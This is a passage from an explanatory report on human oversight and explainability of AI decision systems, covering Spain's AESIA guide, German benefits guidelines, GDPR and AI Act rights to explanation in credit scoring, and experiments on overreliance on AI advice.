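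AESIA restricts the mode to test environments, because using it in normal operation could lead to a real error. Its pump example still needs some care, since it ends with the system communicating the doctor's corrected dose to the patient. To run the test safely, a hospital would need at least the following:

- invented or anonymised patients, and a simulated pump or one without insulin
- no connection to real patients' pumps or phone apps
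- a technical lock that prevents anyone from activating the mode in the version that treats patients
- separate storage, so that the wrong doses enter neither medical records nor future training data
- a debriefing in which doctors learn which doses were wrong, and colleagues to cover their patients during the test

If the pump delivers insulin automatically, there is no approval step to test. The hospital could instead simulate a fall in blood sugar at three in the morning and measure how long someone takes to respond to the alarm. Patients could also practise on a simulator, since they may be the only people close enough to act in time.

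Test results are more useful when compared with records from normal work. If doctors change fewer doses than before but still catch most planted errors, the software has probably improved. If they also catch fewer planted errors, they may have stopped checking.

### Whose autonomy the guide protects

AESIA begins the oversight guide with human agency in the broad sense that people must be able to make autonomous, informed decisions about AI systems. In the practical part, "autonomy" instead means either how much the system does by itself or the overseer's freedom not to use the system, to reject its output or to stop it. The guide covers part of this freedom under the heading "Autonomy to decide".

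The power to override the system belongs to human oversight. It lets a doctor change a dose and an official raise a family's aid, but it gives the patient and the family no choice of their own. Suppose a patient wants less insulin before a long run and the doctor has already approved the usual amount. The doctor's power helps only if the patient can reach the doctor and the doctor agrees.

The guide provides patients with explanations, training and a way to trigger an alert. In the version where patients refill the pump themselves, they can also decline to take the dose. But the guide does not include a way to record that choice, and software that assumed the patient had taken the insulin could get the next dose wrong. The guide also states no role for patients in setting the goals of their treatment, and no right to refuse the system and receive the same care without it.

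Families get reasons and learn what would change the result, which does increase their agency. But they have no stated way to correct false data, request a decision made without the system, or have a different official review a refusal. AESIA's transparency guide gives officials a channel for reporting inconsistent awards to the provider, but families have no equivalent. Other laws may well let them appeal. Still, none of the 32 items of documentation that the oversight guide lists for providers and deployers deals specifically with choices that patients or applicants can make.

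### German guidelines that start with the audience

Twenty German agencies took a different approach to benefits systems in 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft. The Network AI in Employment and Social Protection Services' *Guidelines for the Use of AI in the Administrative Work* are voluntary commitments for public authorities. Their checklist on explanations has four steps:

1. Define the target groups and what each needs from an explanation.
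2. Explain how the system works in general.
3. Explain the decision in a specific case.
4. Choose the methods and tools for explaining it.

The Spanish guide provides three audiences and a set of measures, whereas German staff first have to work out who the audiences are, what they already know and how much time they have. Possible groups include courts, staff representatives, disability officers and subgroups of the public such as immigrants. The same exercise would improve the pump example, because a parent who looks after a diabetic child at night needs to know what to do about an alarm but may not fit the agency's descriptions of physicians, technicians or patients.

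The Network AI in Employment and Social Protection Services also recommends counterfactuals where possible, because people find them intuitive. But it asks whether staff can test explanations beforehand with users and affected persons or their representatives. An aid office that did this might find that families understood a refusal letter but still didn't know which document to send.

The German guidelines give more attention to what members of the public can do. In a risk assessment, staff ask whether people can avoid the system by using another channel, whether they know they can challenge a decision, and how difficult it is to do so. If someone objects, a person should review the substance of the case without using the AI system. Staff also consider what happens during the review, since a family may have to live without the disputed money for a long time.

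The assessment covers pressures on overseers that a forced-error test could miss. Staff check whether officials have enough time and information, and what happens to an official who rejects the system's suggestion. If officials must justify every rejection at length to a superior, they may notice an error and approve it anyway. The Network AI in Employment and Social Protection Services also wants staff to examine how a system preselects cases, because an official who carefully reviews every case on a list may never see the cases the software left out.

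Most of these are questions for an assessment, and a poor answer does not automatically prevent an authority from using the system. For example, if families have no other channel, the system counts as more critical and needs stronger safeguards. This does not give families a right to opt out, but it does require the authority to consider what they can do.

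## Explaining a credit score to the person it affects

A bank clerk who can see what lowered a credit score and can overrule the score has much of what human oversight requires. The loan applicant may still know only that the bank refused the loan. European law gives the applicant a separate right to an explanation, and courts have worked out much of what that right involves in disputes about credit scores.

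### Two articles of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

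A controller may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

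Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), they can also find out whether the organisation makes automated decisions of this kind. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences for them.

The two articles contain elements of all three requirements. Human intervention is a form of oversight, though here it is a right of the applicant and not a routine duty of staff. The rights to express a view and to contest the decision protect the applicant's agency. Article 15(1)(h) concerns explainability, and the other rights depend on it in practice. An applicant who doesn't know that two missed payments caused a refusal might send the bank a new payslip, which wouldn't address the missed payments.

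### When a score is itself a decision

Lenders often buy scores from an agency, which makes it unclear who has decided what. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, groups a person with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether that person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

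On that view, SCHUFA would not have had to explain to OQ how it calculated her score, because the lender had made the decision. The lender probably could not have explained the score either, since lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

The CJEU read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. It also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that the agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that plays a determining role in granting credit. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, whether or not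 the person affected objects.

A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person at the bank signs the decision. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications with scores below its pass mark and a clerk signs 980 refusals. The score has almost certainly played a determining role. If the clerk had checked payslips and rent contracts and refused only 600, the answer would be much less clear, and the judges set no percentage. The number of overrides is evidence of the score's role, just as it is evidence about human oversight.

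MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that, under this test, the effect of a score depends mainly on how lenders behave. The same score could count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another, and the agency may not know which. The German court was left to establish whether the score had determined the lender's decision to refuse OQ credit, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the requirements for lawful automated decisions.

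If a bank improves its human oversight so that clerks actually weigh each case, the score may no longer count as an automated decision, and applicants may lose their strongest legal claim to an explanation of it. Applicants benefit from the careful review, but it does not give them an explanation.

### What the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company had already said, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough.

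The information CK had received, including a score, was also misleading. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, but according to the profiling behind the refusal, she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

A Vienna court that had to enforce the 2019 decision asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

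The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), recognising a genuine right to an explanation, which until then had appeared explicitly only in the GDPR's preamble. However complex its system is, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

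For profiling like CK's, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind Spain's AI agency recommended for families refused aid. The judges said only that the Austrian court "could" accept it, so lenders can't assume it will always be enough.

People need an explanation because they can't usefully comment on a decision or contest it until they understand the reasons for it.

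If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR.

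This leaves much of the checking to officials. CK can demand an explanation and check her own data, but she may have to rely on a judge to compare the explanation with the formula. That is probably an acceptable trade-off for most applicants, who could not audit a scoring model anyway. But the arrangement works only if someone complains and the authority has the staff to examine the model.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

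Germany has replaced the scoring provision at issue in OQ's case with a new section 37a of its data protection act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. Six days later, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026), the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, set out its reading in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten*. Section 37a only creates an exception to the ban on automated decisions, so an agency still needs one of the GDPR's general grounds for processing the data, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Scores that fall outside Article 22 also need such a ground, and the authorities want agencies to take the new section's lists of criteria into account for those scores too.

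The GDPR has not yet changed, but an amendment is under negotiation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be structured as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states were also reluctant. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition.

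The compromise would still help lenders. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Applicants can now argue that a bank with loan officers does not need to automate its refusals, but this change would greatly weaken that argument. The draft would also let controllers charge for or refuse an access request if they can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. This should pose little risk to an ordinary applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them credit, though a bank might test the exception's limits.

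The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once it has its own position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament's position is due in February.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation in some cases that the GDPR may miss. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a clerk is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the uses listed in Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness, but only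 where EU law does not already provide such a right.

Article 86 requires the bank to give the explanation, whereas the SCHUFA ruling can require the agency to give it. A bank could perhaps satisfy Article 86 by saying that it had bought a score, that the score was 38 points too low and that its own staff had found no reason to make an exception. That describes the system's role well, but it is less certain whether the "main elements" also include the reasons for the low score. If they do, a bank that does not have those reasons would have to get them from the agency. The information that Article 13 requires providers to give deployers might help, but its purpose is to let the bank use the system properly.

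It is also unclear whether the right already applies. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, notes that the general application date still holds except for provisions with their own dates. This suggests that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and for credit scoring they start on 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

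### Two ways to explain one score

An invented scoring formula makes it easier to see what these rights could deliver:

Score = 300 + 4 × (monthly income in hundreds of euros) − 25 × (missed payments)

The pass mark is 400. An applicant earns 2,800 euros a month and has missed two payments, so the score is 300 + 112 − 50 = 362, and the bank refuses the loan.

Two simple counterfactuals apply. With no missed payments, the score would have been 412. With the same two missed payments but an income of 3,750 euros a month, it would have been exactly 400. The person can't undo payments they missed last year, and few people can raise their income by 950 euros a month.

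The first counterfactual is most valuable if the record is wrong. Suppose the applicant can prove that one of the two payments arrived on time. The corrected score would be 387, so the application would still be refused. But the applicant would know that, with one missed payment, the income required is 3,125 euros. That figure might be useful to someone who has been putting off asking for more hours at work.

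A contribution explanation instead divides the difference between the applicant and some reference point among the factors. Suppose the average applicant earns 3,000 euros and has 0.4 missed payments, which gives a score of 300 + 120 − 10 = 410. The applicant is 48 points below that:

| Factor | Average applicant | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +120 | +112 | −8 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −50 | −40 |
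| Score, including the base of 300 | 410 | 362 | −48 |

The table shows the applicant that missed payments mattered five times as much as income. It does not show what would have been enough to pass, because it compares the applicant with the average, not the pass mark. A counterfactual does show that, but it can mislead the applicant about what mattered most. Someone who hears only about the 3,750 euros might conclude that the bank turned them down for being poor.

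The bank could print a formula this short in the letter. The CJEU objected to complex formulas, but many applicants could use this one to work out their score with a calculator. A formula that people wrote by hand would probably not count as an AI system under the AI Act, so Article 86 would not apply to it. The GDPR, however, covers automated processing of any kind.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

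American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards is not specific enough. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. These rules apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

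The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one way of picking the reasons from a score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants, which is the method in the table, or compared with people who scored at or just above the pass mark.

The choice of comparison can change the reasons given for a refusal. Suppose people who only just pass earn 2,600 euros on average and have 0.16 missed payments, which gives a score of 300 + 104 − 4 = 400. Compared with them, the applicant loses 46 points for missed payments and gains 8 for income. A lender using the first method could list income as a reason for the refusal, but a lender using the second could not. Neither lender would have made a mistake, but an applicant who compared letters from two lenders with the same formula could reasonably conclude that one of them was wrong.

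| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The controller, which may be the agency | The deployer, such as the bank | The lender |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with significant effects | Those based on the output of most Annex III systems, with significant effects | Refusals of credit, automated or not |
| What the applicant can get | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |

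The American rule is the narrowest in content and probably the easiest to use. Applicants get a short list of reasons, or at least learn that one is available, without first having to establish whether a machine made the decision. But the lender does not have to say how much each reason mattered or what would have changed the result.

### Why complex models make explanations less certain

The invented formula deducts 25 points for each missed payment, whoever the applicant is. In machine-learning models, the effect of one factor often depends on another. Suppose a new model deducts 40 points for each missed payment if the applicant earns less than 3,000 euros, and 25 points otherwise. The same applicant now scores 300 + 112 − 80 = 332. Someone who earns 3,000 euros and has missed no payments scores 420, which is 88 points more.

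How much of the gap comes from income depends on which factor we change first. If we start with the person who has 420 points and lower their income first, the score falls by 8, to 412, and adding the two missed payments then takes off another 80. If we add the missed payments first, the score falls by 50, and lowering the income then takes off another 38. Income therefore accounts for either 8 points or 38, and there is no basis in the formula for choosing between them.

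A common solution is to average over all possible orders. The results are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method for sharing out the gains from cooperation. In this case they are −23 for income and −65 for missed payments, which add up to the full 88. The averages are fair in a precise mathematical sense, but no actual change in the applicant's circumstances corresponds to 23 points. The number of orders also grows from two with two factors to more than two quintillion with 20, so software usually has to estimate the values, and different estimation methods can give different results.

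A model with 200 inputs may have thousands of counterfactuals, or combinations of changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, and somebody has to decide which one the applicant hears about. Some combinations describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 23-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Software can exclude the impossible ones only if someone has specified them.

An explanation can also go out of date. An applicant who misses no payments for two years, by which time the earlier missed payments no longer count, would score 412 under the original formula. If the bank has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 415, it will refuse the loan again. The first explanation was correct when the bank gave it, but the applicant probably read it as a promise. A sensible letter would say that the figures describe the past decision and may change.

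### What each audience needs

The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, published guidance in 2020 that distinguishes six types of explanation:

- Rationale: the reasons for the decision, in accessible terms.
- Responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
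- Data: which data went into the decision and how.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated the person equitably.
- Safety and performance: how accurate, reliable and secure the system is.
- Impact: what effects the system and its decisions may have on the person and on society.

The guidance is mainly about people affected by decisions, but the types are also useful for sorting out what others need from the same score.

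| Audience | What they have to do | What they need in the example | Main types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Correct the data, contest the refusal or apply again later | The two missed payments on record, the counterfactuals, and a person to contact | Rationale, data, responsibility |
| Bank clerk | Decide whether to follow the score | The contributions, how often people with 362 points repay, and signs that the record may be wrong | Rationale, safety and performance |
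| Auditor | Find errors across many cases | The formula, past scores and repayments, and results for different groups | Fairness, safety and performance, data |
| Regulator | Decide whether the scoring is lawful | The auditor's material, the legal ground for processing, and anything the agency calls secret | Responsibility, fairness, impact |

The clerk's tools are a poor substitute for an explanation to the applicant. A clerk might see that 15 in 100 people with this score fail to repay. This helps the clerk decide whether to make an exception, but the applicant cannot dispute a statistic about other people. Unlike the clerk, the applicant knows whether the missed payments really happened, but needs to see the entries to dispute any that are wrong.

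An auditor has to compare many cases to find a pattern, as with the hiring tool and poor microphones. If bills went to the old addresses of people who had recently moved, each refusal letter would still accurately report a missed payment, so one letter would not reveal the problem. A regulator may need more information than the auditor because it also has to judge claims of secrecy. The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks and binds their staff to professional secrecy, so a credit agency can show them its weights without revealing those weights to competitors.

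Two international documents from 2025 help organisations plan for these differences. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification, describes methods for explaining machine-learning models and matches them to the objectives of different groups over a system's life cycle. A bank could use it to choose between counterfactuals and contributions for its letters. ISO/IEC 12792 covers transparency more broadly. It classifies and defines the information that people may need about an AI system, so that a bank and the agency that supplies its scores can agree on what "training data" or "intended use" includes. Following both documents would give a bank well-organised information, but the applicant's right to receive any of it comes from the law.

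### Accurate or only persuasive

All this assumes that the explanation is true, and CK's case shows that it may not be. Critics of explanation duties argue that a company can meet them with a selective or merely plausible account. They say this may leave people worse off than no explanation would, because an applicant who believes the refusal was fair will not contest it.

An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose the formula also deducts 15 points for the applicant's postcode, lowering the score to 347. The bank writes that the main reason for the refusal was two missed payments. This is true, since they lowered the score by 50 points, but without them the score would still have been 397, three points short. The bank doesn't mention the postcode deduction, without which paying on time would have been enough for approval.

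Explanations can also be inaccurate, mostly when the model is complex. Some methods explain a decision by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one applicant's data. If the fit is poor, the formula gives reasons that played little part in the decision. A language model that writes refusal letters could also produce a fluent, considerate explanation unrelated to the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor worried that fluent accounts could mislead overseers. Applicants are easier to mislead because they see only one decision and have nothing to compare it with.

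Every explanation has to select. A letter that listed 200 factors would be complete, but nobody would read it, and according to the American commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. This justifies selection only by a rule that the lender fixes in advance and applies to everyone. In the postcode example, if the rule had been to name enough changes to reach the pass mark, the lender would have had to mention the postcode.

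A stronger reply is that outsiders can test explanations. An auditor can take 500 refusals, make the change that each letter describes, and run the applications through the model again. If 460 pass, the other 40 applicants received a wrong explanation. The test takes little work once the auditor has access to the model. It would have shown that the letter about missed payments was wrong if the lender had said the result would be different without them, but not if the lender had only called them the main reason. Lenders therefore have some incentive to keep their letters vague, which is a good argument for requiring counterfactuals with figures.

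Others would avoid the problem by using simple models, as Spain's AI agency did in its examples. For credit scores based on a few dozen facts about a person, the loss of accuracy may well be small. But a simple model can still be unfair. The invented formula fully explains why the applicant scored 362, but not why a missed payment should subtract 25 points rather than 15. At 15 points, the applicant would have scored 382 and still failed.

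The words "actually applied" require Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, including why that result differed from the favourable score it sent to CK. A plausible explanation of some other calculation does not satisfy the GDPR, and an authority or court can demand the real one. This is probably the best protection available to a person facing a secret model, but it is slow. The Austrian court found in October 2019 that CK had not received a proper explanation, and the CJEU did not rule on what she should get until February 2025.

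## Experiments on overreliance and human review

Explanations are supposed to help overseers as well as inform applicants. People who design oversight often assume that a bank clerk who sees why a score is low will be better at noticing when it is wrong. They infer that a competent person who has an explanation and can override the system has control over it. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, usually by giving people an AI with known errors and counting how many they catch.

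### How to measure reliance

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a reviewer sees each output before making the final decision. When the reviewer rejects a wrong output, they always find the right answer.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 (final decision right) | 4 (final decision wrong) | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 15 (final decision wrong) | 5 (final decision right) | 20 |

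The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and wrong in 20. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Underreliance is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 4 of 80, or 5 percent. The reviewer accepts 76 right outputs and rejects 5 wrong ones, so the final decision is right in 81 cases, one more than the AI would have got right alone.

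The gain is small because the reviewer corrects five errors and introduces four. With AI accuracy *a*, overreliance *o* and underreliance *u*, the general formula is:

Joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

When an AI is more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones. At the same rates of overreliance and underreliance, this reviewer stops improving the results once the AI is right in more than about 83 percent of cases. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer would lower accuracy to 91.5 percent.

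Neither the acceptance rate nor the joint accuracy is enough to judge a reviewer. This reviewer accepts 91 outputs in 100, but that rate doesn't show that three quarters of the errors get through. A more sceptical reviewer who accepted 66 of the right outputs and only 5 of the wrong ones would also make 81 correct decisions. In a hospital, the sceptical reviewer would miss fewer bleeds but order more unnecessary treatment. Which reviewer is preferable depends on the harm each kind of mistake does.

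A comparison group without the AI helps separate overreliance from ordinary mistakes, as in the Spanish agency's forced-error tests. In a yes-or-no task, someone who guesses at random will agree with a wrong AI half the time.

### Explanations that raise agreement

Many early studies reported that explanations improve people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) pointed out that in the studies it reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would improve their results. In one experiment on fake reviews, the explanations seemed to help, since people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help. But the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

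Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. The AI got 84 percent of the reviews right and bonus payments started at 90 percent, so nobody could earn a bonus by copying its answers.

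On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence, they reached 89 percent, better than people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the answer gave 88 percent, which is not a significant difference. Explanations gave no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the example with 100 cases, that would be like people accepting 79 right outputs instead of 76, and 18 wrong outputs instead of 15. Joint accuracy would stay at 81 percent, but overreliance would rise from 75 to 90 percent.

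The book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were obvious to people, who saw after each review whether they had been right and may have learned to trust the AI less.

They also tried to design a better explanation. When the AI's confidence was below a threshold of about 89 percent for the reviews, the screen also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed less often with the uncertain outputs, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Explanations written by a human expert did not improve accuracy significantly either. Yet on the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the expert version of this design called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence.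 An organisation that surveys its users about explanations, as the European expert group's checklist suggests, could therefore get favourable answers about a feature that does not improve their decisions.

### Making people think first

One possible cause is that people form a general impression of whether the AI is competent instead of studying each explanation, and the presence of an explanation improves that impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether an interface could force people to engage with the explanations. They borrowed the idea of "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's quick judgement.

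In one experiment, 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a substitute that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others worked with one of three forcing designs: they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

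The following figures are for finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong. People without AI saw the same meals.

| | Right answer | Accepted the AI's wrong answer | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of right answers. But people with no AI still did much better on these cases than people using any of the AI designs. Someone whose case the AI gets wrong would therefore have had a better chance with an unaided reviewer, even if the AI improves decisions on average.

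Across all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong, people found the ingredient 57 percent of the time with the forcing designs and 56 percent with the simple ones. For the totals to be this close, the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages gives about 67 percent in those cases, compared with 72 for the simple designs. That may still be a good trade-off for oversight, since the most harmful errors are often the ones that go unnoticed.

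Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An employer that chose software by asking staff which version they preferred would therefore probably pick one that reduces overreliance less. The benefit was also uneven. On the full task, including the substitute, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

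### When an explanation makes checking easy

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many will accept the output. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

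They tested this with mazes in five studies, with 731 participants in total. Each maze had four possible exits, so a person who guessed would agree with a wrong AI only a quarter of the time. The simulated AI named the right exit 80 percent of the time. When it gave an explanation, it highlighted a path from the start to the exit it had named. If that exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

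The first study compared small, medium and large mazes. The highlighted path made no notable difference in the small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the large ones, where finding the way unaided is slow and following a coloured line is quick. In the second study, some people got written directions ("left, up, right") that they had to trace themselves. They overrelied more than people with the highlighted path, and about as much as people with no explanation.

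The third study made errors very easy to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people used that version. In the fourth study, raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. The fifth study measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. They valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to understand and the task was hard.

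These results are good evidence that overreliance is not inevitable, but they depend on an unusual kind of explanation. Anyone can compare a path through a maze with the walls, and the path visibly fails if the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately made every explanation reveal the error. Most explanations in credit scoring or hiring don't work that way. A clerk who learns that two missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 40 points knows why the score fell, but still cannot tell whether the applicant would repay the loan.

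An explanation can still help the clerk check the inputs. If it names the two payments and links to the bank records, the clerk can find out in a minute whether they were late. This catches errors in the inputs, but a reviewer who has confirmed that the inputs are correct may then trust the conclusion more than is warranted.

### What more than a hundred experiments have in common

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

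| Comparison | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

In the first two rows, AI helps people do better than they would alone, but on average the combination does worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. For human oversight, the comparison with the AI alone is usually more relevant, because the reviewer is there to improve on what the system would have done without them. The most troubling result is therefore in the last row, where adding people made the results worse when the AI was more accurate than they were.

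In one of the underlying papers, people did different tasks with the same interface and equally accurate AI. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both on fake hotel reviews and on pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human review will add less to average accuracy as AI systems improve, unless the reviewers have information that the system lacks.

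Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. This finding averages over many kinds of explanation, so it is compatible with the maze studies, in which some explanations worked and others did not. But it does not support a provider's assumption that adding a standard explanation feature improves oversight.

Combining people and AI also had different effects depending on the task, with losses when people had to choose between fixed options (−0.27) and apparent gains when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain was not significantly different from zero, and only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from creative tasks. In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate, fixed parts of the task, so it is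 unclear whether the losses come from the people themselves or from having them make the final decision in this way.

Results varied widely between experiments, and most experiments used measures like accuracy, which count all errors equally. A radiologist who wrongly overrules ten harmless outputs but catches one fatal error lowers average accuracy and is probably still worth having.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

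Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether reviewers protect people from discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, for which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

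The applicants were real people who had taken part earlier, when 528 members of the public completed two tasks. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among its inputs and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

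Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Those with an AI saw an overall grade and a grade for every characteristic, so a screen might show two plus signs beside "male" and a minus beside "female". The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

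The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the disadvantage for men but did not reduce the nationality bias. With the generic AI, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. An explanation that showed the discrimination, together with a warning, did not stop it from influencing their decisions.

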